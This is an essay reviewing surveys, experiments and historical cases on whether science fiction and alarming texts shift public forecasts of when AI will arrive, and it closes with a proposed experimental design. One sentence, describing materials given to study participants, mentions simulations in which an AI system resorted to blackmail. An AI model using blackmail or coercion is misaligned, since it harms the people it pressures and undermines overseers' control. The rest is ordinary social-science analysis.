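### Attitudes to artificial intelligence

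Most earlier studies of science fiction audiences, including those on AI, measured support or similar attitudes rather than beliefs about when technology will arrive. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI, as were people who followed the news more.

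In *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence through Entertainment Media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey of Americans to study what people think AI is like. Respondents who considered on-screen AI realistic were more likely to picture real AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a surveillance tool or a threat to jobs. The kind of AI people picture can affect when they predict it will arrive.

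AI researchers are of special interest because they both forecast the technology and build it. *What AI Researchers Read*, by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, draws on interviews with some of them about their reading. Interviews can show how a scientist believes a book influenced her, but not whether researchers who read science fiction expect human-level AI earlier than colleagues who don't. Grace and colleagues could test this by adding one question about reading to their large surveys of AI researchers.

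### Surveys that asked for dates

Since 2021, the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* has asked Americans to estimate when advances in AI will arrive. In the first wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) asked 1,232 adults how many years it would be until robots or AIs were sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering. Unlike the two formats common in expert surveys, this question attaches no probability to the year. One respondent may therefore give the year by which she thinks sentient AI is as likely as not, while another gives the earliest year that seems realistic.

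In the first wave, the median answer was ten years, excluding people who answered "never". In the second wave, which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) carried out with 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, it was five. ChatGPT was released between the two waves. The report on the second wave describes the change as statistically insignificant, but in their later paper on the same survey, Anthis and colleagues describe the public's timelines as shortening.

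A change in the instructions may have contributed to the fall. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and -1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 the codes were reversed. Anyone who overlooked the instructions and typed 0 to mean "now" would have been excluded from the median in 2021 but counted as the earliest possible answer in 2023.

Respondents in 2023 also reported a statistically significant increase in exposure to stories and information about AI compared with those in 2021. The exposure question combined films, comics and television with news, product descriptions, blogs and scientific papers, so the increase doesn't show that fiction led people to predict earlier dates. The release of ChatGPT filled the news with AI and gave people a direct reason to expect more of it, which could explain both the greater exposure and the earlier dates.

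Within the 2021 data, greater exposure predicted people's answers to seven of nine questions about the future of sentient AI. Most of those questions were about how people would treat such AIs, and the report's discussion does not single out the questions about dates. Pauketat and colleagues note that the regressions on dates produced very large coefficients because many respondents named years very far away. Any link found by that method would depend heavily on the respondents who gave the most distant dates. Even a solid link could come from news coverage rather than fiction.

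In a supplementary survey in the summer of 2023 that dealt more directly with fiction, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked 1,099 adults how far they agreed with the statements "I am a sci-fi fan" and "Reality matches science fiction" (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). They also asked them to guess how many years it would take to create the first artificial general intelligence, the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. They deliberately left these terms undefined to see how people responded to them unaided. Most people expected such systems within a few years, and some may have pictured something not much more advanced than ChatGPT.

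Pauketat and colleagues found that science fiction fans trusted AI more, felt more positive about it and were more concerned about how people treat it. People who thought that reality matches science fiction also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it, but they saw slightly more risk in it. Pauketat and colleagues do not discuss whether either group gave earlier dates for the arrival of advanced technology.

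Anyone could check this, because the Sentience Institute's survey data is free to download and reuse. The simplest analysis would compare fans with everyone else on the share who answer "never" and on the median date, counting "never" as later than any date. The survey also recorded age and experience of AI at work, so the analysis could repeat the comparison among people who are similar in both. With about 1,100 respondents, it would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as about 0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

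The statement about being a fan would be the better one to use. A person might agree that reality matches science fiction because she thinks human-level AI will arrive soon, and a correlation between that answer and an early predicted date would then reflect the same belief measured twice.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, describe a third wave from late 2024 and summarise the American public as expecting sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. The institute ran another wave in 2025 and has begun to study the effects of stories about AI (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

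In the 2024 wave, the researchers gave the same questions to a nationally representative sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where academics recruit paid participants. The Prolific sample scored about a third higher on exposure to stories and information about AI. In that sample, 32% had read a book about the ethics or moral status of AI, compared with 15% of the national sample, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29%. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. A study of fiction that recruits from such a website may therefore find few people who are new to AI stories. Adjusting for demographics would not fix this, because factors such as age, income and politics explained little of the gap on most measures.

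### What the Swedish survey adds

A Swedish survey shows how much the American medians depend on how researchers treat people who doubt the technology will arrive. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports 1,026 responses from a random sample of adults, collected between June and October 2024. The survey first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only people who said yes then chose a period, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

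About 72% of the Swedish respondents said it would never happen, 13% expected it within ten years, and the rest expected it later. Leaving out those who said "never", as the American researchers did, would put the median between 11 and 15 years away. With everyone counted, the median answer is "never". The two countries' results are not directly comparable, because doing every job is a different milestone from sentience, and the Swedish question offered a choice between "will" and "will not". Even so, a median of a few years may describe only the people who think the milestone will be reached at all.

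Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people whether they expected certain AI developments and, separately, when. They did not ask about science fiction or any other media, but their results are useful here because the two answers had different predictors. Education was the strongest predictor of people's general outlook on AI. People with higher education were more likely to belong to a group that expected medical advances, better living standards and few of the harms. But among people who thought a given development would happen, education had no significant correlation with the date they chose. Self-rated knowledge of AI helped to distinguish optimists from sceptics but was almost unrelated to dates, except that people who claimed more knowledge expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

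Age differences suggest that how likely people think a technology is may not show how soon they expect it. Younger Americans thought mind uploading and terraforming more likely than older Americans did, yet among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people gave earlier dates. These findings concern different countries and technologies, and the Swedish correlation was weak (-0.19). But a group can be more confident than others that something will happen and also expect it later, and this could be true of science fiction fans.

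### Why fans may have differed all along

If the AIMS data did show earlier dates among science fiction fans, the most likely objection would be that people who already expect intelligent machines may seek out films about them. The 2025 study's researchers accept that beliefs could influence viewing, but add that few people probably have views about mind uploading or terraforming strong enough to shape their media habits. That seems fair for those two technologies, but it is less convincing for AI, which many people now use and argue about.

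A third factor, such as working in technology, could also produce the link between science fiction and earlier forecasts, even among people without strong views. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 200 work in technology. Of these, 60% expect human-level AI by 2040, compared with 30% of everyone else, and within each group fans and non-fans of science fiction are equally likely to expect it. Three quarters of the technology workers are fans, compared with one quarter of the rest. Overall, 43% of fans then expect human-level AI by 2040, compared with 32% of non-fans. Science fiction has no effect in this example, and the gap arises because fans are more likely to work in technology.

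Researchers can remove such a gap by comparing fans and non-fans within each occupation, if they asked about occupation. The study of uploading and terraforming adjusted for age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and total viewing. It did not separately measure general interest in technology, although following science news partly captures that. The 2023 AIMS supplement reports correlations with being a fan without any such adjustments, so some of the fans' trust in AI may reflect their age or their jobs.

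Self-reports are another problem because people have to remember how much they watch and decide for themselves what counts as science fiction. One respondent may include superhero films, while another may think only of space travel. Random errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker. Systematic errors could create a false link, for example if people who are excited about technology remember more of the science fiction they have seen.

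The questions also omit much that could matter. The 2025 study covered films and television but not books, while the AIMS statement about being a fan does not distinguish readers from viewers. Someone who watched science fiction every day for twenty years and then stopped would score low on a question about current viewing, even though cultivation theory is about long-term exposure. Neither survey recorded when the stories were set, so they cannot distinguish fans of near-future thrillers from fans of stories about galactic empires.

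### What a panel study would add

In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, usually months or years apart. The AIMS waves are not a panel because each one draws a different national sample. A panel lets researchers compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones, so lasting differences between people, such as a lifelong interest in technology, no longer distort the result. Researchers would then measure how much people's predicted arrival dates shift after they take up science fiction between waves, using members whose habits stay the same as a control group.

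With three or more survey waves, researchers can also examine which change tends to come first. If heavy viewing in one year predicts an earlier forecast date the next year, but an early date does not predict heavier viewing, it becomes more plausible that fiction influences the forecasts. Lee and Niederdeppe used this kind of time-lagged analysis in *Genre-Specific Cultivation Effects* (2010) to study television and fatalism about preventing cancer. The same approach would suit AI, with every wave asking for the date in the same format and using the same definition.

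A panel still could not rule out causes that change over time. A member who takes a job at a software company between waves may start watching science fiction with her new colleagues and also revise her predicted date because of what she sees at work. Members who lose interest in the subject may stop answering. Researchers could learn more by asking members which films and books they had finished since the last wave and looking up the year each is set. If stories set in the 2030s were associated with earlier predicted dates and stories set in the 2300s were not, a general interest in technology would be a less convincing explanation, though people who expect AI soon might still prefer stories set in the near future.

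## Experiments in which people read a story, a scenario or a date

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read fiction about AI and then recorded when they expect AI to arrive. Several experiments used part of that design. In one, people received a date but no story. In others, they read a story or an alarming article and then answered questions about worry, policy or the odds of a catastrophe.

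### A date without a story

In the closest experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about automation when they hear that it is close. (Zhang also led the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers described earlier.) They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to the abstract of their paper, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three groups read that "transformative AI" would bring job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no such text.

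A longer account, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the texts. In each one, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. These estimates are beliefs about timelines, but they concern jobs, and Grace and colleagues got much later dates from AI researchers when they asked about occupations than when they asked about tasks.

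People whose text named a nearer year for the job losses did not meaningfully change their view of when those losses would come, but those who read about the rapid progress of systems such as ChatGPT predicted automation somewhat sooner. UC Merced gives neither result in years, so "somewhat" could mean one year or five. The two findings are compatible if any text about fast progress made automation seem closer, whichever year it named.

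That would be a weak anchoring effect. If the dates had influenced people as strongly as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel did, the estimates of those who read 2026 and those who read 2060 would have differed by twelve years, which Menon and Zhang would probably not have dismissed. However, their participants had an advantage over Tversky and Kahneman's, because most people know something about how their own job works and how quickly it changes.

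Menon and Zhang also asked about worry and policy. They started from construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. This implies that a nearer threat should feel more pressing, but in general it did not. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which warnings about automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it.

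Taken individually, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than the nearer dates. In March 2024 the year 2026 was less than two years away, and respondents had good reason to doubt that machines would replace teachers and nurses by then. If Menon and Zhang are right, readers may find a novel set three years ahead less credible than one set later.

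The evidence for the credibility explanation is thin, though. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Also, the fact that only the 2060 text had a significant effect does not show that it worked better than the other two. Suppose the texts raised worry by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 points, and a rise had to reach 0.14 to be significant. Only the third rise would be significant, although chance could easily explain the differences between the texts. The rise in concern across the three texts combined is also consistent with those differences being due to chance. A researcher could test the credibility explanation by comparing worry in the 2026 and 2060 groups and asking all participants how believable the forecast was.

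### Warnings about the near future

Unlike a bare date, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives readers reasons to accept its forecast. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave a passage from the essay to people who work in AI. He emailed about 1,090 of them, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. 111 took part, and 87 of those continued past the reading.

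Software randomly assigned each person one of four passages. Field describes the first, by Aschenbrenner, as a vivid near-future scenario. The second was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the third came from the computer scientist Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it doesn't discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human extinction.

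Field asked participants to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after the reading. He did not ask for an arrival date. The statement closest to a timeline belief was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it before the reading. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. None of the passages significantly changed people's ratings, though there was a slight drift towards concern about catastrophic risks. People responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the magazine article.

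With about 22 people per passage, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Ratings of the statement about distance had a standard deviation of 1.31 points before the reading. If the spread was the same afterwards, a comparison of two groups of 22 would have a margin of error of about ±0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Subtracting each person's first rating would narrow the margin, but not enough to detect a small change. The statement also combines a date with a judgment about what deserves worry. An expert who moved her date forward from 2070 to 2045 might still think AGI too far away to worry about.

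When Field asked participants what they had found implausible, one compared the order-of-magnitude improvements in the reading to the extrapolations from Moore's law in Ray Kurzweil's books. Another complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph. Field does not say which passage each comment was about, but these two seem to be about Aschenbrenner's. Both experts were disputing the method behind the date. Novelists usually don't explain how they chose a date, so readers have less to dispute but also less reason to believe it.

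*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that a single session of reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages of alarming excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report of simulations in which an AI system resorted to blackmail.

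Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor was about 147,000 in favour of a change in this view, but 7 in favour of no change on an index of six questions about AI replacing people.

Two of those six questions come close to asking for a date. Participants chose whether AI would be as good as or better than human doctors at managing medical treatment "in 10–20 years", and answered a matching question about teachers. The results for each question on its own were inconclusive. The questions are also too coarse to detect some changes in timing, since someone who moved her date for an AI doctor from 2035 to 2030 would have given the same answer both times.

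The experiment still shows how easily a researcher could mistake dread of AI for a belief that it will arrive sooner. If Hou and colleagues had asked only about AI's effect on society, the result would have looked like strong evidence that alarming texts change beliefs about the future of AI in general. They had no comparison group and compared the 97 participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, but answering twice is unlikely to explain a shift as large as the one on society.

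Prior knowledge may explain part of the difference between Field's experts and these readers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a nonfiction book Soares co-wrote. Respondents estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

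These people had chosen to attend, and they all heard the same discussion, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening in a sympathetic crowd. Experts who arrived with high estimates also had less room to raise them. But the pattern is what we would expect if newcomers have few other sources to weigh against the latest thing they heard.

### Stories followed by questions about worry and policy

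*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, using short stories rather than the nonfiction of the earlier studies. The stories dealt with biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each came in two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. Ward's team had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story each, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

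Concern rose whichever story people read. It rose slightly more after a story about one victim, by 0.06 points on the measure of concern (standard error 0.03). Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of that difference. The researchers could not assign vividness at random, so some other feature of those stories could be responsible. There was also no comparison group that read about something else, which makes the general rise in concern hard to interpret.

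Most of the stories came from news reports, but the most compelling one was invented. It was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed at some point in the future. Readers evidently did not need the event to have happened to find the story compelling. Ward's team measured only concern, so we don't know whether the story made readers expect such an attack sooner.

In an experiment described in Good Authority, a political science publication, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used survey questions instead of a story. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", a phrase that critics say borrows its force from films. Young and Carpenter varied whether the survey used that phrase. They also gave everyone a list of popular science fiction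 films and series and asked which they had seen. Half the participants answered this before the questions about weapons, and half answered it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the early reminder of the films changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably caused the extra opposition. However, a result found in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one found in the whole sample.

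If the result is real, it fits the idea of availability. A reminder can only bring to mind films that a person has seen, so it should have little effect on someone who has seen two and more on someone who has seen twenty. The result also suggests a very cheap study of timeline beliefs. A researcher could again ask half the sample about films at the start and the other half at the end, but replace the questions about weapons with one about when human-level AI will arrive.

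For the most elaborate of these experiments, described in *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about their own lives under hypothetical conditions. A participant first fills in a form about her circumstances. The system uses it to write the opening of an event in her life, predicts the consequences for her and arranges them into a plot. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, the system suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

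Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system in two randomized experiments, neither about AI. In the first, with 1,007 people, the treatment group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, the treatment group wrote about an attack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made story on the same issue, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

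The table gives the difference between the people who wrote about the issue and each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy attitudes, satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

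A difference of 0.36 means that the average writer felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the people who read a story, if the scores follow a bell curve. The ready-made stories differed from the written ones in more than who wrote them. The one on science funding was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, a more hopeful subject than a long wait for a doctor. So the first column does not show how much of the difference comes from making a story personal.

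Ashkinaze and colleagues measured "closeness" by asking people whether they could imagine the effects on their own lives and whether the issue felt relevant to them. Psychologists count time as one kind of psychological distance, along with space, social connection and likelihood, but these questions had little to do with time. A participant could vividly imagine a day without card payments or navigation and still think an attack on satellites was a century away. Menon and Zhang instead brought a threat closer in time while leaving it impersonal, which generally did not make people more worried.

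Some participants objected to particular details, which is relevant to how readers might react to a precise date. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in what people said had worked and in what they said had not. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Policy attitudes still changed more in that experiment than in the first, so a story can affect a group even when some of its members find it implausible.

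As at the Harvard event, the effect was largest among people who knew little about the subject. Compared with reading a story, writing about science funding raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations in that group and by 0.16 among the rest. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that attitudes about satellite security changed more because fewer people had settled opinions on it. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the previous two years. By that reasoning, a novel about human-level AI would have influenced readers more in 2015 than it would now, when people hear about AI every day.

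They also measured narrative transportation, or how absorbed readers were in the story. Their analysis suggests that personal relevance, more than absorption, explained why the writing changed attitudes. They measured both at the same time and randomized neither, so this is weak evidence about the mechanism at best. If personal relevance does matter more, most novels about AI may be at a disadvantage, because they can absorb a reader but cannot be about her own street and job.

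All these studies took measurements soon after the reading or writing, so a passing mood could explain some of their findings. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), an experiment on climate fiction by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues, tested how long such effects last. People who had just read a story about climate change differed slightly from a control group in several beliefs and attitudes about global warming, but a month later the differences were no longer statistically significant. By contrast, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that a story's influence on factual beliefs grew over two weeks, perhaps because readers remembered its claims but forgot that they came from fiction. Neither experiment was about dates, and together they don't make clear whether a change in a reader's expected date would fade.

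### An episode that persuaded nobody

Researchers have tested whether stories change values and attitudes more often than whether they change beliefs about what is happening in the world. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) tested whether a 44-minute episode of the television series *The X-Files* changes such beliefs. In the episode, a secret elite uses alien technology to plot the takeover of the United States. Thirty-seven Belgian participants watched it and then rated three statements, including one that some groups secretly possess extremely advanced military technology. Another 41 rated the statements before watching.

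On a scale from 1 to 7, the viewers' average agreement was 4.35 and the control group's was 4.83. The episode seemed, if anything, to have put people off. The standard errors of the two averages were 0.22 and 0.17, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.22² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.28.

The difference of −0.48 therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.03 to +0.07. Taken at face value, the result rules out anything more than a very small increase in agreement, but it is consistent with anything from no effect to a drop of a full point.

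That makes the sample look more informative than it was. The interval is about 1.1 points wide, and it excludes nearly all increases only because the estimate happened to be negative. If the two groups' averages had been equal, the interval from a sample of this size would have included a rise of half a point. Nera and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 60% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

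The same weakness would be serious in an experiment on arrival dates. If readers' dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, which is modest for such answers, an experiment with 78 people could easily fail to detect that a story had brought their dates forward by ten years, or half a standard deviation.

Nera and colleagues repeated the study with 166 people in Britain, who read a recap and watched only the last eight minutes of the episode. This time they expected the episode to reduce agreement, and again found no difference. When they combined the two studies, the data favoured no effect over a positive effect by 20 to 1, and over an effect in either direction by about 4.5 to 1. This is good evidence that the episode did not increase belief in conspiracies, and weaker evidence that it did not reduce it.

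Other fiction may still change such beliefs. Nera and colleagues contrast their result with an older study, in which Oliver Stone's film *JFK* changed viewers' beliefs about the assassination of President Kennedy. Stone presented his film as the product of rigorous inquiry, and its plot does not involve aliens. The British viewers rated the alien part of the *X-Files* plot well below the midpoint for being based on fact. A scenario with dates, sources and a sober tone is more like *JFK* than *The X-Files*, so this null result is weaker evidence about such a scenario than about a novel with starships in it.

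In the second study, people who already tended to suspect conspiracies enjoyed the episode more. According to the analysis, this was because they found it more plausible and coherent. If people who already expect advanced AI soon likewise enjoy stories about it more, any early dates in the surveys of science fiction fans could reflect that preference.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

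A decisive experiment would need to have people read fiction and estimate when a technology will arrive, with enough participants to detect a shift of a few years. Researchers would randomly assign ordinary adults to five groups. Two groups would read the same story about human-level AI, set three years in the future for one group and forty years for the other. Another two would read a factual-looking report with the same events and the same two dates. The fifth would read a story of similar length with no AI in it.

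The story has to be believable in both years. A plot set in one room, with no brand names or street scenes, would let the writer change the year and little else. One story would not be enough, since any result might be peculiar to it. With three stories by different writers, each in both editions, the researchers could check whether the effect appears in all of them.

Straight after the reading, participants would see one definition of human-level AI and say how likely it is ever to exist, then how likely it is to exist by each of several fixed years. Questions about worry and regulation would come later, so that the researchers would not mistake a darker mood for a belief that AI will arrive sooner. At the end, the researchers would ask which year the story was set in and how believable that year was. This would test Menon and Zhang's suggestion about credibility without drawing attention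 to the date too early.

The choice of probabilities over years has a practical reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' averages, when answers have a standard deviation s, researchers need roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

people in each group. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) lets one compare the two formats, because AI researchers and members of the public predicted views on the subject in both. When people named a year, the standard deviations ran from 118 to 433 years. At best, then, a three-year shift in the average would take some 25,000 people per group. When they gave a probability by a fixed date, the standard deviations were between 25 and 29 percentage points, and about 420 to 520 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point shift.

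Comparing medians would take fewer people, so the experiment could still ask for a year, but asking for probabilities also keeps people who doubt the technology will arrive in the data. On the 2023 fixed-years curve for AI researchers, the probability rose from 30% at 20 years to 50% at 40 years, or one percentage point a year. If the public's curve is about as steep, a three-year shift would change the probability by about three points. With 1,000 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference slightly larger than that.

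The five groups would then need 5,000 people. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session of reading and questions that averaged 38 minutes. At that rate, paying participants for the first session would cost $82,500.

Comparing the two editions of the story would show which mechanism is at work. The table gives the predictions of several mechanisms, relative to the group that read no AI story. These predictions hold only if that group's typical date falls between 2030 and 2067.

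| If the story works mainly by | Readers of the 2030 edition expect AI | Readers of the 2067 edition expect AI |
|---|---|---|
| anchoring them on its date | earlier | later |
| making human-level AI seem possible | earlier | earlier |
| making AI seem possible, but only when its date is credible | no earlier, with more saying it will never come | earlier |
| nothing, because readers set fiction aside | no earlier | no earlier |

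Even if readers disregard a date in a story, a date in a report might still change their forecasts. The difference in forecasts between readers of the two reports would show how much a date influences people when they take the text as information, and the difference between readers of the two editions of the story would show how much it influences them in fiction. If the first difference were clearly larger, readers would be discounting the date because a novelist had supplied it.

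A month later, all five groups would answer the date questions again, in a survey with a different title and no mention of the story. If 700 people in each group came back, the researchers could detect a difference of about four points. They would need to check that the people who dropped out had given similar answers the first time, whichever group they were in.

Researchers should also be wary of excluding people who fail a reading test. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine, which removed 3% of those who read the alarming packet but 19% of those who read one of the neutral ones. If a test removes more careless readers from the group given a dull report than from the group given a gripping story, the groups are no longer alike, and the difference between them no longer comes only from the texts. The safest analysis keeps everyone who was randomly assigned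 to a group, including those who skimmed.

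## Historical cases before AI: invasion novels, space travel and nuclear war

The experiment described above would give stories to 5,000 people. Some older works reached millions within weeks, and contemporaries recorded what the public expected. Three episodes are useful because the fiction set a major event in the near future: a German invasion of Britain, a journey to the Moon and a nuclear war. But readers and viewers were not chosen at random, and the news that inspired the writers also reached people who never read or watched their works.

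### British invasion stories

In May 1871 *Blackwood's Magazine* published *The Battle of Dorking*, in which an old man tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking army landed in England fifty years earlier and routed its defenders in the Surrey hills. George Chesney, an army engineer who wanted military reform, wrote it anonymously. It sold tens of thousands of copies as a pamphlet, and other writers quickly published sequels and rebuttals. That September the prime minister, William Gladstone, warned an audience at Whitby against alarmism and named the story as an example.

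Gladstone evidently thought that readers were taking the story seriously, but we cannot tell from his speech how many of them expected an invasion or when they expected it. Regular opinion polling in Britain began only in 1937, so historians of this period have to rely on sales, speeches and letters. Sales are the weakest evidence, because people may buy an invasion story for entertainment or because they are already afraid. The British had reason to be afraid in 1871, because Prussia and its allies had just defeated France, which many people had considered the strongest military power on the Continent. The war alarmed the British public and gave Chesney his plot, so it could account for much of the alarm that followed his story.

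The *Daily Mail* began serialising William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* in March 1906, which set the invasion four years in the future. Lord Roberts, a famous field marshal who was campaigning for compulsory military training, endorsed it. The newspaper's owner had the German line of march redrawn to pass through towns where he hoped to find new readers, and advertised which districts the invaders would reach the next morning.

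Le Queux also wrote about German spies who posed as waiters and barbers while preparing for the invasion, and readers sent him reports of suspicious foreigners. Christopher Andrew describes what followed in *The Defence of the Realm*, his history of the British security service MI5. The War Office heard of five cases of alleged German espionage in 1907 and 47 in 1908. In 1909 James Edmonds, who ran its small counter-espionage section, took such reports to a government committee, including some passed on by Le Queux. The committee concluded that Germany had an extensive spy network in Britain, and that autumn the government set up the Secret Service Bureau, from which MI5 and MI6 descend. Germany had only a handful of agents in the country, who were mainly interested in the navy.

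Le Queux's influence on the spy scare is easier to trace than Chesney's on the alarm of 1871, because Le Queux personally passed on reports that resembled his own plots. These reports show that people believed spies were already in Britain, but not that they expected an invasion by 1910. Suspicion also had many causes besides fiction. Germany had been enlarging its navy since 1898, and a crisis over Morocco in 1905 and 1906 had raised fears of a European war. A separate official inquiry, which heard Lord Roberts's case at length, concluded in 1908 that a large surprise invasion was impracticable as long as the navy controlled the sea. Invasion stories therefore contributed to the spy scare, but nothing in the record shows that they changed when the public expected a landing.

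By the time American television produced an invasion story, researchers could poll the audience. ABC's series *Amerika*, broadcast in February 1987, showed the United States under Soviet occupation, with the troops flying a United Nations flag. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), a Washington think tank, reported on a survey by William Adams of George Washington University. Before the series, 49% of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job, compared with 50% of those he polled again afterwards. That question did not measure whether Americans came to expect an occupation. Still, if a week of prime-time television did not change their opinion of the organisation whose flag the occupiers flew, a newspaper serial may not have changed Edwardian opinion much either.

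### Reaching the Moon

Some polls on space travel asked about dates. Edwards-Levy collected many of them for CNN in *Would you go to the moon?*, using the archives of the Roper Center at Cornell University. The last row of the table comes from Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

| Year | What pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Whether "men in rockets will be able to reach the moon" within 50 years | 15% yes |
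| About five years later | Their confidence in the same prospect | 38% yes |
| 1957 | When people would reach the Moon | About 40% within roughly 25 years, 14% "never, silly" |
| December 1959 | Which country would get there first | 44% Soviet Union, 35% United States |

The share of Americans who expected a Moon landing within half a century more than doubled in about five years. During that time they often saw space travel in films and magazines. *Destination Moon*, which the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein co-wrote, opened in summer 1950 and showed private industrialists building an atomic rocket. From March 1952 to April 1954, *Collier's* magazine ran an illustrated series on how people would get into space. Walt Disney followed with three television programmes, two in 1955 and one in December 1957.

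Of these, only *Destination Moon* is plainly fiction. Scientists and engineers wrote much of the *Collier's* series, including the rocket designer Wernher von Braun, who told readers to expect a crewed space station within ten or fifteen years. He and his colleagues also explained their plans in Disney's programmes, which also included cartoons and a dramatised flight around the Moon. Anyone whose expectations changed because of von Braun was responding to an expert's forecast, although it was unusually well illustrated.

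Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, cannot have caused the rise from 15% to 38%, because the Soviet Union did not launch it until October 1957. Disney's first programme, broadcast in March 1955, probably also came too late. That leaves *Destination Moon*, *Collier's* and real progress in rocketry as possible causes. American engineers had been launching captured German V-2 rockets in New Mexico since 1946. The United States also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, which may have made other feats of engineering seem less far-fetched.

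For *Destination Moon* to have directly produced the whole rise, at least 23 of every 100 adults would have had to see it and change their answer from no to yes, which is implausible for a single film. It could have contributed a few points and made some readers more receptive to *Collier's*. Nobody seems to have asked people in the same survey what they had seen and when they expected a landing, and a researcher would need at least that data to estimate the film's share.

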